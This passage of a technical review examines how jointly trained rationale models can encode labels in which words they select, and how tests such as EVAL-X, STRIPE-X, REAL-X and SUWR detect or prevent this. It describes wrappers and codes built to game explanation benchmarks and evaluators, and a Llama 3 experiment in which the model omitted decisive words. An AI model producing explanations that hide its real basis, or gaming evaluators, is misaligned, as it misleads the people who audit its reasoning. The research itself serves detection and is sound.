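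A predictor can also reach high training accuracy on meaningless words without a code. Liu and colleagues trained a selector only to keep about 10% of each review. It received no feedback about the labels, so it couldn't learn a code for them. A predictor trained on its selections still reached about 95% accuracy on the training data. The selections contained little sentiment, since a predictor trained on full reviews got only about 58% on them. The first predictor had apparently memorized accidental patterns, and it did much worse on new reviews. A real code would keep working on new reviews, because the selector can classify them and signal the result. High accuracy can therefore be evidence of a code only on held-out texts.

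Liu and colleagues also trained a second selector to pick words that would make RNP's predictor give the wrong label. It succeeded very often, which they take as proof that the predictor had learned trivial patterns. But a beer review that praises the color may also criticize the foam. The selector could have succeeded by picking such criticism, so its success rate doesn't show which explanation is right.

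### Rationales that change when the meaning does not

Zheng and colleagues examined the selector's behavior instead of looking for a particular code. They replaced single words in sentences from movie reviews and recorded whether the rationale changed. They tested the policy-gradient version of RNP and the model of Bastings and colleagues, both jointly trained. The latter gives each word a weight between zero and one, and they counted any word with a weight above zero as selected. Both models selected roughly a quarter of the words.

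For each noun, verb or adjective, BERT generated 30 replacements that fit the sentence. Zheng and colleagues kept only those that a dictionary database listed as synonyms, then used the one BERT ranked highest. For example, "the story loses its bite" became "the narrative loses its bite". Five graduate students checked 100 of the new sentences and judged that 91 had the same sentiment as the originals. In all 91, they thought the original rationale still supported the prediction. The analysis covers only replacements that left the model's prediction unchanged.

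The rationale changed after 22.6% of the replacements for RNP and 33.5% for the other model, usually by one word. These changes were at the replaced word itself 78.3% of the time in RNP but only 29.6% of the time in the other model, where many were five or more words away. The changes weren't confined to a few sentences. The other model often added or dropped words that have little to do with sentiment, such as determiners and prepositions. Some of its changes may be trivial, though, because a weight that rises from zero to slightly above zero counts as a change.

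Zheng and colleagues then tested whether people could learn to predict the selector's choices. Graduate students with machine learning experience studied ten examples of a sentence before and after a replacement, with the model's real rationales marked. For each of 20 new examples, they had to say which of two pairs of rationales was the model's. They were right in 45 of 80 answers, or 56%. Guessing would do at least that well about one time in six, but 80 answers are too few to rule out a modest ability to predict the selector. A true success rate of 65% would also fit this result.

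Instability of this kind is not evidence of encoding. A pure position code would look perfectly stable in this test, because the predictions didn't change and the selector would have kept choosing the same position. A selector can also be unstable without revealing anything about the label. If two adjectives support the label equally well, a small change elsewhere may switch the choice from one to the other. Zheng and colleagues suggest that unstable choices could serve as subtle cues, but the choices would have to vary with the label, which they didn't measure. They did show that words outside the rationale affect which words enter it, which a code requires. Their results also suggest that looking at examples is a poor way to detect a code, unless it is as simple as always picking the first sentence.

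### Correct answers without the claim

Clearer evidence comes from the fact-checking dataset FEVER, where a model can't reliably predict the label without seeing the claim. Each input is a claim followed by a Wikipedia passage, and the label states whether the passage supports or refutes the claim. In *Investigating Unfaithful Behavior in Neural Rationale Models*, a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, Holvoet (2025) first checked that the passage alone doesn't reveal the label. BERT reached 93% validation accuracy with the full input, but only 53% when trained on passages without claims.

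Holvoet then trained a selector and a predictor jointly, both based on BERT, to classify the input from 10% or 20% of its tokens. The loss included an extra penalty for selecting any part of the claim:

L_claim = Σ m_t, summed over the tokens of the claim.

A generator and predictor that didn't use a code to pass along the label would have to incur this penalty or do little better than chance. The penalty doesn't specify a code or directly reward one, so the networks had to learn any code during training.

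In nine of ten runs, the selector learned to keep at most 2% of the claim, yet validation accuracy was between 70% and 82%. The best run at each length selected none of the claim and reached 82% on the validation set, and 80% and 78% on the test set. When Holvoet gave the same selections to the BERT model trained on full inputs, its accuracy was 49%.

The extra accuracy must come from the choice of words, so this is encoding under the definition from Puli and colleagues. The selector may do this without passing on a finished verdict. For the claim "Harris Jayaraj is Indian", it kept the composer's name and the words "Indian" and "Telugu" from the passage. Such a selection may indicate what the claim was about, and the predictor could then infer part of the answer itself. In either case, the rationale omits the claim on which the answer depends.

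Holvoet could not work out what the code was. The selectors trained with the penalty favored nouns and numbers and rarely chose verbs, and one rationale included the word "papua" six times. Holvoet also tried to estimate each word's contribution to the prediction, but this took too much computation to give clear results on inputs this long. Holvoet suspected that the mask carried the label but left that analysis to future work, so nobody has run Jacovi and Goldberg's mask-only probe on these models.

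A second dataset, MultiRC, gave weaker evidence of leakage. Each input combines a passage, a question and a proposed answer, and the model judges whether the answer is correct. With a penalty on selecting the question and answer, validation accuracy was 58% to 60%, compared with 74% for BERT on the full input. The thesis reports no accuracy for passages alone on this task, so it is unclear how much of the 60% requires a code.

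The penalty shows that joint training can produce a code when honest selection is costly. Holvoet also trained 14 models on FEVER without it. In six of them, the trained predictor was 21 to 37 percentage points more accurate than the full-input BERT on the same selections. Four of the six kept 10% of the input and two kept 20%. At each length, the runs differed only in the random seed, and some of the others showed no gap at all. (A separate loss that Holvoet designed to shrink the gap made large ones rarer.)

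A gap alone can be misleading, because a model trained on complete inputs may handle fragments badly even when they contain the answer. That could explain part of the 21-point gap in a run that kept 42% of the claim, but not the results of two other runs. Those runs kept only 2% and 4% of the claim and reached 85% and 86% validation accuracy, while BERT trained on passages alone reached 53%. They are the strongest cases of spontaneous encoding in the thesis. Validation accuracy did not distinguish them from the runs that kept most of the claim, which scored between 81% and 88%.

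## Testing a selection with an independent evaluator

Holvoet's comparison on FEVER, between a predictor trained with the selector and one trained without it, can serve as a general test for codes. Holvoet calls the difference in their accuracy the degree of unfaithfulness:

u = accuracy of predictor(m ⊙ x) − accuracy of independent predictor(m ⊙ x)

Without the penalty for selecting the claim, u averaged 21 percentage points for models that kept 10% of the input and 11 points for those that kept 20%. Unlike Jacovi and Goldberg's mask-only probe, this measure concerns correct answers that the joint predictor actually gives and an independent evaluator can't reproduce.

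The gap can't be much larger than the joint predictor's lead over guessing, so a code produces a small gap on a hard task. On MultiRC, one model trained with a penalty kept none of the question or the proposed answer, and its gap was 3 points (58% against 55%) because it barely beat guessing. A model trained without the penalty kept 19% of the question and answer and had a gap of 11 points. Ranking the two models by u would put the one that omitted the question first.

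The result also depends on which independent predictor one uses, and the two most obvious choices can both mislead.

### Full-text classifiers and retrained classifiers

The first choice of evaluator is a classifier trained on complete texts, as in Holvoet's experiments. Because it was not trained on fragments, it can misclassify a rationale that contains real evidence, making it seem that the selector encoded the label in its choice of words.

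Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, showed that a classifier's behavior on full texts does little to constrain its behavior on fragments. They studied two scores from the ERASER benchmark. Comprehensiveness is the confidence a classifier loses when the explanation's words are removed from the text. Sufficiency, with the sign they use, is the classifier's confidence on the explanation alone minus its confidence on the full text. The two scores sum to at most 1.

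Hsia and colleagues put a wrapper around an ordinary classifier. The wrapper uses a second BERT model to detect whether the input is a complete text, an explanation or the remainder of a text. On film reviews, this detector was right 85% to 94% of the time. For complete texts, the wrapper passes on the original classifier's output. For explanations it reports full confidence in the predicted label, and for remainders it reports none. The wrapper raised the comprehensiveness score of explanations based on attention weights from 0.18 to 0.89, although the predictions and explanations on complete reviews stayed the same. Even randomly chosen words reached a combined score of 0.77 with the wrapper, while the best real method reached 0.37 without it. The wrapper was designed to game these scores, and it works because fragments look so different from complete texts that a model can treat them in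 any way without losing accuracy on complete texts.

The second choice is to train a new classifier on the selections, so that the fragments it evaluates resemble its training data. But the new classifier can then learn a position code, just as the original predictor did. ROAR ("remove and retrain"), a benchmark from Hooker and colleagues (2019), retrains a model after changing its inputs according to an explanation, and Jethani and colleagues reject it as a test for codes for this reason.

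Retraining on the words left out doesn't solve the problem. Puli and colleagues analyze this form of ROAR and a score based on FRESH. Both train a new model on the words left out and give a selection the best score when that model can only guess. ROAR blanks out the selected words, and the FRESH score deletes them.

The counterexample is again the three-coin label, which usually copies a when c is 1 and b when c is 0, with a selector that keeps only the coin being copied. The complement contains b and c when c is 1, and a and c when c is 0. In both cases, the remaining coins don't help predict the label, so the new model gets only half the labels right. Both tests therefore give the selection a perfect score even though it omits c. They miss c because it helps predict the label only in combination with the copied coin, which is not in the complement.

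### Training an evaluator on random masks

Jethani and colleagues designed EVAL-X, an evaluator that is trained on incomplete inputs but has no opportunity to learn a code. For text, the procedure would work as follows.

1. Take a labeled text and flip a fair coin for each token. Keep the token on heads and blank it out on tails.
2. Train the evaluator to predict the true label from what remains, with new coin flips each time the text comes up.
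3. Freeze the evaluator and run the selector on held-out texts.
4. Give the evaluator the selected tokens, in their original positions, and compare its accuracy with the joint predictor's.

In symbols, training looks for the evaluator q that maximizes

E[ log q(y | r ⊙ x) ], where each r_t is 1 with probability 0.5.

The random mask r is independent of the text and the label, so the pattern of gaps doesn't help predict the label during training. The best possible evaluator outputs P(y | x_v = a), the probability of each label given only the values in the visible positions. If a position code selects the word "really" at the start of a review, this evaluator makes only a weak prediction, because the word is weak evidence for either label.

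Jethani and colleagues tried EVAL-X on three joint methods: L2X, INVASE and BASE-X. The table shows percent accuracy on handwritten digits and chest X-rays.

| Data | Method | Own predictor | EVAL-X | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | L2X | 96.0 | 11.4 | 84.6 |
| Digits | INVASE | 93.1 | 50.3 | 42.8 |
| Chest X-rays | L2X | 75.0 | 54.0 | 21.0 |
| Chest X-rays | BASE-X | 74.3 | 51.7 | 22.6 |
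| Chest X-rays | INVASE | at least 73.0 | 52.3 | at least 20.7 |

L2X selected a single pixel per digit. An accuracy of 11.4% is about what a model would get by always answering "1", the most common digit. The pixel's value was therefore useless for identifying the digit, and nearly all of the 96% came from its position. EVAL-X identified half the digits from INVASE's pixels, five times the rate of guessing, so those pixels contained evidence about the digit as well as a code.

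With a fair coin, a random mask over 100 tokens of text keeps about 50 of them, and the chance that it keeps ten or fewer is roughly 1.5 in 10¹⁷. EVAL-X would therefore never train on a selection as short as a typical rationale, and the problem of unfamiliar inputs returns in a milder form. This might affect INVASE's 50.3%, but it doesn't affect the digit result for L2X, because one background pixel gives any evaluator almost no information.

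In their experiments, Puli and colleagues take the training masks from the explanation method's selections and shuffle them randomly among the texts. This trains the evaluator on masks of the right length while breaking any link between a mask and the label of the text it covers.

### High scores for selections that hide something

Even a perfect EVAL-X can prefer a code to an honest selection. The argument depends on the definition of encoding from Puli and colleagues, in which the selector's choice adds information about the label beyond the selected values. They prove that this happens exactly when, for some selections that really occur, two conditions hold together:

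- The values don't settle whether the selector would pick them: P(E_v = 1 | x_v = a) < 1.
- Knowing whether it picked them changes the prediction: P(y | x_v = a, E_v = 1) ≠ P(y | x_v = a, E_v = 0).

The coin example meets both conditions. You can't tell from the value of a whether the selector chose a, since that choice depends on c. When a is 1, the label is 1 with probability 0.9 if the selector chose a, and 0.5 if it didn't. If the selector instead chose between a and b by flipping a fourth, unrelated coin, the first condition would still hold but the second would fail, so the selection would be arbitrary but wouldn't encode anything.

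The definition of encoding is strict when applied to real text. A selector that always keeps the strongest opinion word in a review encodes a little, because keeping "decent" reveals that the review contains no stronger opinion word. Almost any selector that searches the text for good evidence encodes to some extent, so it is more useful to know how much a selector encodes than whether it does.

Puli and colleagues call a test a weak detector if it gives its best possible score only to selections that don't encode, and a strong detector if it ranks every selection that doesn't encode above every selection that does. ROAR and the FRESH score aren't even weak detectors, because the coin code encodes and still gets their best score.

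EVAL-X meets the weak standard when the score is the average log-probability that it assigns to the correct label. The highest possible score is the one that the full input would get. A selection can reach it only if its values predict the label as well as the full input does, which leaves nothing for the selector's choice to add. But reaching that score may take more features than the user allows. In the coin example it takes two: c and the coin that c points to. These are the scores, in natural logarithms:

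| Selection | Encodes? | Average log-probability |
|---|---|---|
| c and the coin it points to | No | −0.33 |
| Only the coin that c points to | Yes | −0.44 |
| Always a | No | −0.61 |
| Always c | No | −0.69 |

Puli and colleagues prove that, in the example, the code has the highest EVAL-X score of any selection limited to one feature. The same could happen with any rationale model, since these models always limit the number of words. Choosing the short rationale with the highest EVAL-X score can therefore mean choosing a code.

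The usual accuracy gap would not detect this code. The joint predictor, which takes into account which coin the selector chose, copies that coin and is right 90% of the time. An ideal EVAL-X assigns the same label a probability of only 0.7, but it also copies the coin and is right 90% of the time, so u is zero. Only the log-probabilities differ, at −0.33 for the joint predictor and −0.44 for EVAL-X. In simulations on nearly the same data, Puli and colleagues confirmed that several codes reach the best achievable EVAL-X score when it is measured by accuracy or by AUROC, which measures how well a model ranks positive cases above negative ones. EVAL-X therefore fails even the weak standard when scored in either way.

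### A penalty for information in the choice

To get a strong detector, Puli and colleagues subtract a penalty from the EVAL-X score. They call the result STRIPE-X:

STRIPE-X = EVAL-X − α φ, with φ = E[ I(E_v ; y | x_v = a) ].

The term φ is the information the selector's choice gives about the label beyond what the selected values give. It is zero exactly when the method doesn't encode. In the coin example, φ is about 0.10, so a weight α of 20 lowers the code's score from −0.44 to about −2.5.

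The penalty also provides a threshold for detecting encoding. A selection that doesn't encode scores at least −H(Y), the score for ignoring the input and always assigning each label a probability equal to its frequency. With two equally common labels, that is −0.69. Any lower score indicates encoding, if the estimates are accurate.

To estimate φ, Puli and colleagues train a second model to predict the method's selection from the selected values. Sometimes this model also receives the label. If the label helps it predict the selection, the selection depends on the label in a way that the values don't explain.

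The proof that STRIPE-X is a strong detector requires α to be large enough, and detecting a weaker code requires a larger α. Puli and colleagues set α to 20 throughout. With two balanced labels, this guarantees that any method whose choices leak more than about 0.05 bits scores below the threshold, but a method that leaks less could score above it. Raising α catches weaker codes but also magnifies errors in the estimate of φ, which could push a method that leaks nothing below the threshold.

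The tests were compared on images made of four patches, with two colors on the left and two animals on the right. The upper color determines which of the two animals decides the label, "dog" or "cat". Higher scores are better in every column.

| Selection | Encodes? | ROAR | EVAL-X | STRIPE-X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The color and the animal it points to | No | 0.69 | −0.34 | −0.38 |
| Always the lower animal | No | 0.59 | −0.61 | −0.61 |
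| Only the animal the color points to | Yes | 0.69 | −0.41 | −0.87 |
| The patch that best supports the prediction | Yes | 0.69 | −0.41 | −1.30 |
| Upper or lower color, depending on the prediction | Yes | 0.51 | −0.69 | −5.95 |

ROAR gives two of the codes the same score as the best honest selection. It does mark down the position code in the last row, where the location of the blank patch in the remaining image helps to reveal the label. EVAL-X puts the best honest selection first but ranks two codes above "always the lower animal". Only STRIPE-X places both honest selections above all three codes. (REAL-X, a training method that relies on an evaluator of this kind, chose the selection in the third row on every image when limited to one patch.)

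The top row also shows how imperfect these evaluators are. The color and the correct animal completely determine the label, so an ideal evaluator would score 0. The trained network scored −0.34, an error much larger than the 0.07 gap between this selection and the two best codes under EVAL-X.

### Explanations written by a language model

STRIPE-X needs only the inputs, labels and selections, so it also works on explanations that don't come from a selector network. Puli and colleagues applied it to Meta's language model Llama 3. They gave the model their reviews that end with either "that is it" or "oh wait, reverse the adjectives", and asked for the sentiment about the movie and the words it based its answer on.

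The ending of each review determined which of two adjectives described the movie. When one review's ending made the day "resplendent" and the movie "hollow", Llama 3 selected only "hollow". When the ending reversed the adjectives, it selected "resplendent". In more than 70% of the reviews, Llama 3 selected the adjective that described the movie and left out the ending.

They scored the 8,136 of 10,000 reviews in which the model made one of its five most common selections. The EVAL-X score was −0.50, well above −0.69, so EVAL-X alone would not have indicated a problem. The estimate of φ was 0.114, which lowered the STRIPE-X score to −2.78.

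The prompt instructed Llama 3 to include every word it had looked at, and Puli and colleagues take the omission as a failure to follow that instruction. But it also asked for "as few words as possible", and leaving out the ending is a reasonable way to do that. A length penalty similarly rewards a selector for dropping a control flow feature. The experiment covers one model from 2024 and one artificial type of review, so it can't show how often language models encode in ordinary use.

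*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports results for newer models on a different test. Several other models use a model's explanation to predict that model's behavior, and the explanation counts as highly misleading if they all predict incorrectly. About 15% of explanations from two small open models were highly misleading, compared with about 7% of those from frontier models. The test doesn't measure encoding, so the lower figure for frontier models isn't evidence that they encode less than Llama 3 did.

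### Two codes that pass on film reviews

Hsia and colleagues tried to defeat EVAL-X on real text. They took a BERT classifier that labels film reviews with 92.5% accuracy and constructed rationales from its predicted label, using no other information about how it reached the prediction. They counted a code as detected if accuracy under EVAL-X was more than 10 points below the model's own.

Their first code ranks words by how much more often they occur in training reviews with the predicted label than in reviews with the other label, then keeps the top few that appear in the text. The second looks for tokens that lead EVAL-X to output the desired label. With access to EVAL-X's weights, one such token per review is enough to make its prediction match the classifier's every time. For the case without access to the weights, Hsia and colleagues trained four imitations of EVAL-X on the same public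 data and chose tokens by majority vote.

The table gives accuracy under EVAL-X in percent, with a dash where they report no result.

| Tokens kept | Word-frequency code | Majority-vote code |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61.5 | 84.0 |
| 5 | 77.6 | – |
| 10 | 83.7 | 80.0 |
| 20 | 89.4 | – |
| 50 | 91.7 | 83.0 |
| 70 | – | 87.5 |
| 100 | 92.4 | 91.0 |

The word-frequency code passes at 10 tokens or more. At 10 tokens it passes only narrowly, since accuracy varied by about 5 points between evaluators trained with different random seeds, and some of them would have failed it. By 100 tokens, the drop in accuracy has almost disappeared. Hsia and colleagues report that the majority-vote code passes at 50 tokens or more. By their criterion the one-token version also passes, because the model's accuracy with it was 89.0%, only 5 points higher than the evaluator's. When the score is AUROC, the majority-vote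 code passes at every length.

The two codes expose different weaknesses. The first selects words that indicate the label, such as praise in a review that the hidden classifier labels positive, so EVAL-X correctly rates them as informative. But in a mixed review, the classifier's prediction determines whether the reader gets praise or complaints. This is essentially the disguise that Zheng and colleagues described, tested on real reviews. The second code exploits the evaluator's mistakes, and its tokens don't have to mean anything to a person.

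The proof that EVAL-X's optimal selections never encode is about log-probabilities from an ideal evaluator. Hsia and colleagues describe their codes as scoring optimally under EVAL-X, but they measure accuracy and AUROC from a trained evaluator, so their result doesn't contradict the proof. Puli and colleagues accept that a trained evaluator is vulnerable. They construct a case in which the evaluator wrongly treats one source of pure noise as a sure sign of label 1 and another as a sure sign of label 0. A selector can then get a perfect score by picking the noise source that matches each label.

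### What a clean score permits one to conclude

Suppose a beer-review model keeps 15 words per review, classifies appearance with 86% accuracy, and reaches 84% under an evaluator trained on shuffled masks. The selected words then support the labels nearly as well as the joint predictor's accuracy implies, even without the pattern of selection. This rules out a pure position or punctuation code, unless the selector exploits flaws in the evaluator. Ordinary training doesn't reward the selector for exploiting them, because it doesn't use the evaluator. Hsia and colleagues had to search deliberately for such flaws, so their second code is a greater concern when developers tune a model to do well on the test.

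The score does not show why the selector chose those words. It may have classified the review first and then picked supporting phrases. A STRIPE-X score well above the threshold would be evidence against this. However, prediction is much harder for the model that predicts the selection on ordinary reviews, where nearly every mask is different, than it was with five common selections or four image patches.

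A clean score also doesn't show that the joint predictor uses the meaning of the selected words. The predictor could rely on their positions even if the words are sufficient for the evaluator. A clean score doesn't rule out spurious correlations either, because the evaluator learned from the same correlated ratings.

An evaluator trained on the dataset's labels tests whether the selected words are evidence for those labels. Puli and colleagues would replace the labels with a model's outputs to test whether the words explain that model's decisions, including its mistakes. A rationale could pass one test and fail the other, most obviously on reviews that the model misclassifies.

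## Training a predictor that cannot learn the code

A code works only if the predictor learns to decode it. In joint training it can, because it learns from the selector's masks together with the labels. Several methods remove or weaken that link while still using the predictor to train the selector. The most direct is REAL-X, from Jethani and colleagues, which trains its predictor on random masks, as they do for EVAL-X.

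### Random masks for the predictor, chosen masks for the selector

REAL-X repeats three steps for each batch of labeled examples.

1. For each example, draw a random mask r that keeps each feature with probability 0.5, and draw a second mask s from the selector.
2. Update the predictor to raise log q(y | r ⊙ x), the log-probability it gives the correct label when it receives the randomly masked input.
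3. Update the selector to raise log q(y | s ⊙ x) − λ Σ s_t, without changing the predictor.

The predictor scores the selector's masks in step 3 but never learns from them, so encoding the label in the mask's positions does not help the selector. Jethani and colleagues also tried fully training the predictor before the selector, and the results were nearly identical.

BASE-X is a control for the effect of REAL-X's random masks. It uses the same penalty and optimization method as REAL-X but trains its predictor on the selector's masks. On handwritten digits, REAL-X reached 93.8% accuracy with its own predictor and 86.7% under EVAL-X, while BASE-X reached 92.8% with its own predictor and 56.9% under EVAL-X. For the digits 1 and 7, BASE-X sometimes kept only a few pixels or none, so its selector appears to have encoded the label through the absence of pixels.

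This comparison somewhat favors REAL-X, because its predictor and EVAL-X have the same training objective. If both had optimized it perfectly, they would give identical predictions and the gap would be zero. The remaining 7 points therefore probably come from selections that happen to suit the errors of one network.

Three synthetic datasets are a better test because their relevant features are known. In each, the sign of x₁₁ determines which formula produces the label. The table gives percentages for these datasets in order.

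| Method | Kept x₁₁ | Relevant features found | Selected features that were irrelevant |
|---|---|---|---|
| REAL-X | 100 / 100 / 100 | 98.4 / 96.7 / 93.5 | 10.7 / 6.3 / 2.6 |
| BASE-X | 35.0 / 24.5 / 27.2 | 84.7 / 75.6 / 83.5 | 1.3 / 1.6 / 1.1 |
| INVASE | 41.1 / 47.2 / 37.6 | 80.6 / 80.4 / 86.3 | 1.3 / 3.1 / 1.1 |
| L2X | 24.3 / 31.2 / 61.5 | 78.5 / 81.1 / 81.0 | 22.0 / 20.2 / 19.0 |

REAL-X always kept x₁₁ because its predictor can't infer the feature's sign from which features are missing. Without x₁₁, the predictor can't determine which formula applies.

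Jethani and colleagues also asked two radiologists to compare the four methods' selections on 50 chest X-rays, some of which showed an enlarged heart. The radiologists ranked the methods by whether the visible regions were enough for a diagnosis, with ties allowed. REAL-X had the best average rank at 1.08, followed by BASE-X at 2.29, INVASE at 2.85 and L2X at 3.57. This is good evidence that REAL-X left useful regions visible, although a radiologist can't tell from the regions why the selector chose them.

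### The cost of learning every subset

REAL-X selected far more irrelevant features than BASE-X or INVASE on two of the three datasets, and slightly more on the third. Jethani and colleagues attribute this to requiring the predictor to work with random selections. Oosterhuis, Lyu and Anand (2024) ran REAL-X on the same kind of data in *Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage for Interpretable Machine Learning*, and their results were much worse. They found 41.9% irrelevant features with the pair of formulas for which Jethani and colleagues had found 10.7%. Different tuning may account for some of the gap. REAL-X again kept x₁₁ every time, but its predictions had the lowest AUROC of the five methods they compared on all three datasets with a control flow feature.

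On images of digits and clothing, they found that REAL-X was even less accurate than a method that keeps the same pixels in every image. They suspect that REAL-X overfits and that the random masks interfere with training.

Training the predictor may be difficult partly because it has to learn so many subsets. Eleven features have 2,048 subsets, few enough for Jethani and colleagues to train a separate model on each. EVAL-X, a single network, had an AUROC only 0.001 to 0.027 lower than the separate models. But a text of 100 tokens has about 1.3 × 10³⁰ subsets. EVAL-X's lack of training on short rationales also matters more in REAL-X, because there the selector learns from the predictor's outputs on them.

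A lower probability of keeping each token would train the predictor on more short fragments. Jethani and colleagues didn't test REAL-X on text, so their results don't show how well either version would find rationales in reviews.

### Noise that makes a code unreliable

A less drastic approach keeps joint training but corrupts the rationale before it reaches the predictor. *Unsupervised Selective Rationalization with Noise Injection* (Storek, Subbiah and McKeown, 2023) replaces some of the selected words with random ones during training, but not at test time.

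The chance of replacing a word depends on its TF-IDF score, which is high for words that are frequent in one text but rare in others. For a word w in a text of |d| words,

P(replace w) = p |d| (s_max − s_w) / Σ (s_max − s_v),

where s_w is the word's score, s_max is the highest score in the text, and the sum runs over all its words v. The setting p is the average chance of replacement across the text. The word with the highest score is never replaced, while commas and words like "the" are replaced most often. The random substitutes also tend to be unimportant words, so that they don't mislead the predictor about the label.

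A selector and predictor might use a comma to signal one class and a full stop to signal the other. If the average score in a review is half the maximum and a comma scores close to zero, the noise replaces the comma 40% of the time with p = 0.2. The predictor can no longer rely on the comma, so the selector does better by choosing words that the noise is unlikely to replace, such as "cloudy" or "delicious".

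A selector could still use a code despite the noise. It could keep three commas instead of one, and at least one would survive about 94% of the time. The noise also changes words without moving them, so a code based on the position or number of selected tokens could be unaffected.

Storek and colleagues tested the method on a model that used BERT as both selector and predictor, and averaged each result over five random seeds. The model kept 20% of the tokens in film reviews and 20% of the sentences in MultiRC and FEVER. The larger film dataset combines 40,000 IMDB reviews for training with 2,000 annotated reviews for testing.

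| Dataset | Accuracy without noise | Accuracy with noise | Rationale F1 without noise | Rationale F1 with noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, smaller set | 84.0 | 85.7 | 36.4 | 38.6 |
| Film reviews, larger set | 82.4 | 87.9 | 27.6 | 33.3 |
| MultiRC | 66.1 | 66.4 | 19.3 | 23.8 |
| FEVER | 82.1 | 78.2 | 36.7 | 39.5 |

Rationale F1 rose on every dataset, though the gain on the smaller film-review dataset was only weakly significant (p < 0.1). Accuracy fell by about 4 points on FEVER, even though the noise level there was only 0.05. One possible reason is that common words matter more in fact-checking. Replacing "not" in the claim that a film "did not star" an actor could reverse the correct answer, whereas a film review usually contains other signs of whether it is positive. Raising the noise level eventually lowered F1 on every dataset, and the best level ranged from 0.05 on FEVER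 to 0.3 on MultiRC.

An experiment with a weaker selector fits the idea that noise discourages codes. Storek and colleagues froze the selector's BERT weights, which left it much less able to learn its own representation. On the larger film set, adding noise raised the frozen selector's F1 only from 30.0 to 30.5, but raised the fully trainable selector's from 27.6 to 33.3. The trainable selector was worse than the frozen one without noise and better with it, as we would expect if a powerful selector uses its extra capacity for a code until noise makes the code unreliable.

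Noise may instead have helped simply by preventing a few runs from going badly wrong, for whatever reason. Without noise, the trainable model's accuracy had a standard deviation of 8.6 points across seeds, compared with 1.8 points with noise. Storek and colleagues measured agreement with human annotations but didn't test the selections with an independent evaluator, so their results can't separate the two explanations. They also found that the model sometimes skipped common words that belonged in the rationale, such as "film", presumably because it had learned to avoid them when trained with noise.

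### A penalty for disagreeing with an independent classifier

Holvoet turned the accuracy gap between a joint predictor and an independent one into something a model could train against. The additional term, called the unfaithfulness loss, is

L_u = (1/n) Σ (y_i − ŷ_i)².

Here y_i is the joint predictor's output for example i, before conversion to probabilities, and ŷ_i is the output of a BERT classifier given the same selected words. The classifier is trained on full texts beforehand, and its weights stay fixed. Full-text guidance instead compares the predictor with a classifier that receives the whole text. If the joint predictor infers a label from a selection that gives the fixed classifier little information, their outputs differ and the loss rises. The ordinary prediction loss still applies, so wrong answers are penalized even when the two outputs agree.

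Holvoet reports that the new term lowered the average gap on FEVER from 21 to 8 percentage points for models that kept 10% of the input, and from 11 to 3 points for those that kept 20%. But the five individual runs with the term at 10% average about 10 points, so the term reduced the gap by roughly half at 10% and by about 70% at 20%. The largest gap in any run fell from 36 to 20 points at 10%, and from 37 to 8 at 20%.

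A gap can shrink because the selected words become more informative or because the joint predictor gets worse. At 10%, the fixed classifier's accuracy on the selections rose from an average of 62% to 71%, while the joint predictor's validation accuracy fell from 83% to 81%. Most of the narrowing therefore came from better selections. The joint predictor's average accuracy fell further on the test set, from 79% to 74%. At 20%, its accuracy didn't fall on either set.

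Holvoet used the same BERT classifier in the loss and to measure the gap, which makes these results less convincing. A selector could lower the penalty by finding fragments that exploit quirks of this classifier, and the measured gap would shrink even if the fragments were useless to another evaluator. The share of the claim that the models selected is better evidence, because the loss doesn't refer to the claim. This share ranged from 2% to 94% without the loss and from 59% to 99% with it.

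The evidence from MultiRC is too limited to support the same conclusion. At each length, Holvoet trained only one model with the loss. At 20%, that model's gap was 4 points, while three runs without the loss had gaps of 11, 1 and 2. Holvoet also didn't combine the loss with the penalty for selecting the claim, so it is unclear whether the loss would prevent a code when training discourages an honest selection.

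Training the selector first and the predictor afterward, as FRESH does, avoids co-adaptation. But FRESH's masks still helped predict its decisions in Jacovi and Goldberg's mask-only probe, and a predictor trained on such masks could learn to use that information.

### How a selector can exploit an independent predictor

A predictor that can't learn a code still has fixed biases, which the selector can learn to exploit. The word-frequency code from Hsia and colleagues chose words only to support a label already predicted from the full text. It showed that such words can easily lead a model trained on random masks to predict that label. In REAL-X, a model of this kind provides the selector's training signal.

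A review might praise a beer's color and complain about its foam. The predictor might assign a 90% probability to a negative rating when it receives only the complaint, and 50% when it receives both remarks. If the selector can infer from the rest of the text that the rating is negative, keeping only the complaint lowers the cross-entropy from 0.69 to 0.11 and reduces the length penalty. Training rewards the selector for classifying the review first and then omitting the evidence against that classification. This is a dominant selector, even though the predictor correctly treats the complaint as evidence of a negative rating.

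The selector can also exploit the predictor's mistakes. In one experiment, Hsia and colleagues chose a single token from each film review to make one imitation of EVAL-X output the desired label. Four evaluators trained with different random seeds then classified the reviews from those tokens with an average accuracy of 82%, which varied by about 11 points. Some of the tokens were probably real sentiment words, but if networks trained in the same way share some mistakes, testing REAL-X with EVAL-X will miss part of the problem.

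Leakage is possible even when the predictor makes no mistakes. Oosterhuis and colleagues give an example with two fair coin flips, x₁ and x₂, each worth 0 or 1, and a label y equal to their sum. They use it to show how a jointly trained selector and predictor can encode the label, but the selector can also exploit an ideal independent predictor. That predictor predicts the average, 1, when it receives neither flip. It predicts 1.5 if it receives only a 1, and 0.5 if it receives only a 0.

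A selector with access to both coins can keep no coins when the sum is 1, because the default guess is then exactly right. When the sum is 0 or 2, it keeps one coin, for a squared error of 0.25. On average, it keeps half a coin and the error is 0.125, even though the predictor decodes nothing from the selector's choice. If that choice revealed nothing about the hidden coins, keeping half a coin on average would give an error of 0.375, and reducing the error to 0.125 would require keeping one and a half coins.

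Oosterhuis and colleagues confirmed that REAL-X does leak in practice. They used ten binary features, with a label that depends on the products of five pairs, and gave every method all 1,024 possible inputs. Because the problem is small and fully known, they could closely approximate the lowest error that any leak-free selector can reach for a given number of features. REAL-X achieved a lower error than that limit, as did L2X, INVASE and a third joint method, TabNet. This is possible only if their selections carry information beyond the values of the selected features.

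### What a selector without leakage has to give up

Oosterhuis and colleagues prove that a selector can be free of leakage only if the probability of each selection depends solely on the values it includes. If changing a hidden word can change which words the selector keeps, the selection reveals something about the hidden word. Their method, SUWR (sequential unmasking without reversion), meets this condition.

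1. Start with every feature hidden.
2. Using only the features revealed so far, decide whether to stop.
3. If not, choose one or more further features to reveal, again using only those already visible, and return to step 2.
4. When the process stops, predict the label from everything revealed. No feature can be hidden again.

On the datasets with a control flow feature, SUWR always kept x₁₁ and had a higher AUROC than REAL-X and the joint methods. On the pair of formulas where REAL-X selected 41.9% irrelevant features, SUWR selected 20.0%. Its predictor and selector can train together because the selector never has access to anything outside the rationale.

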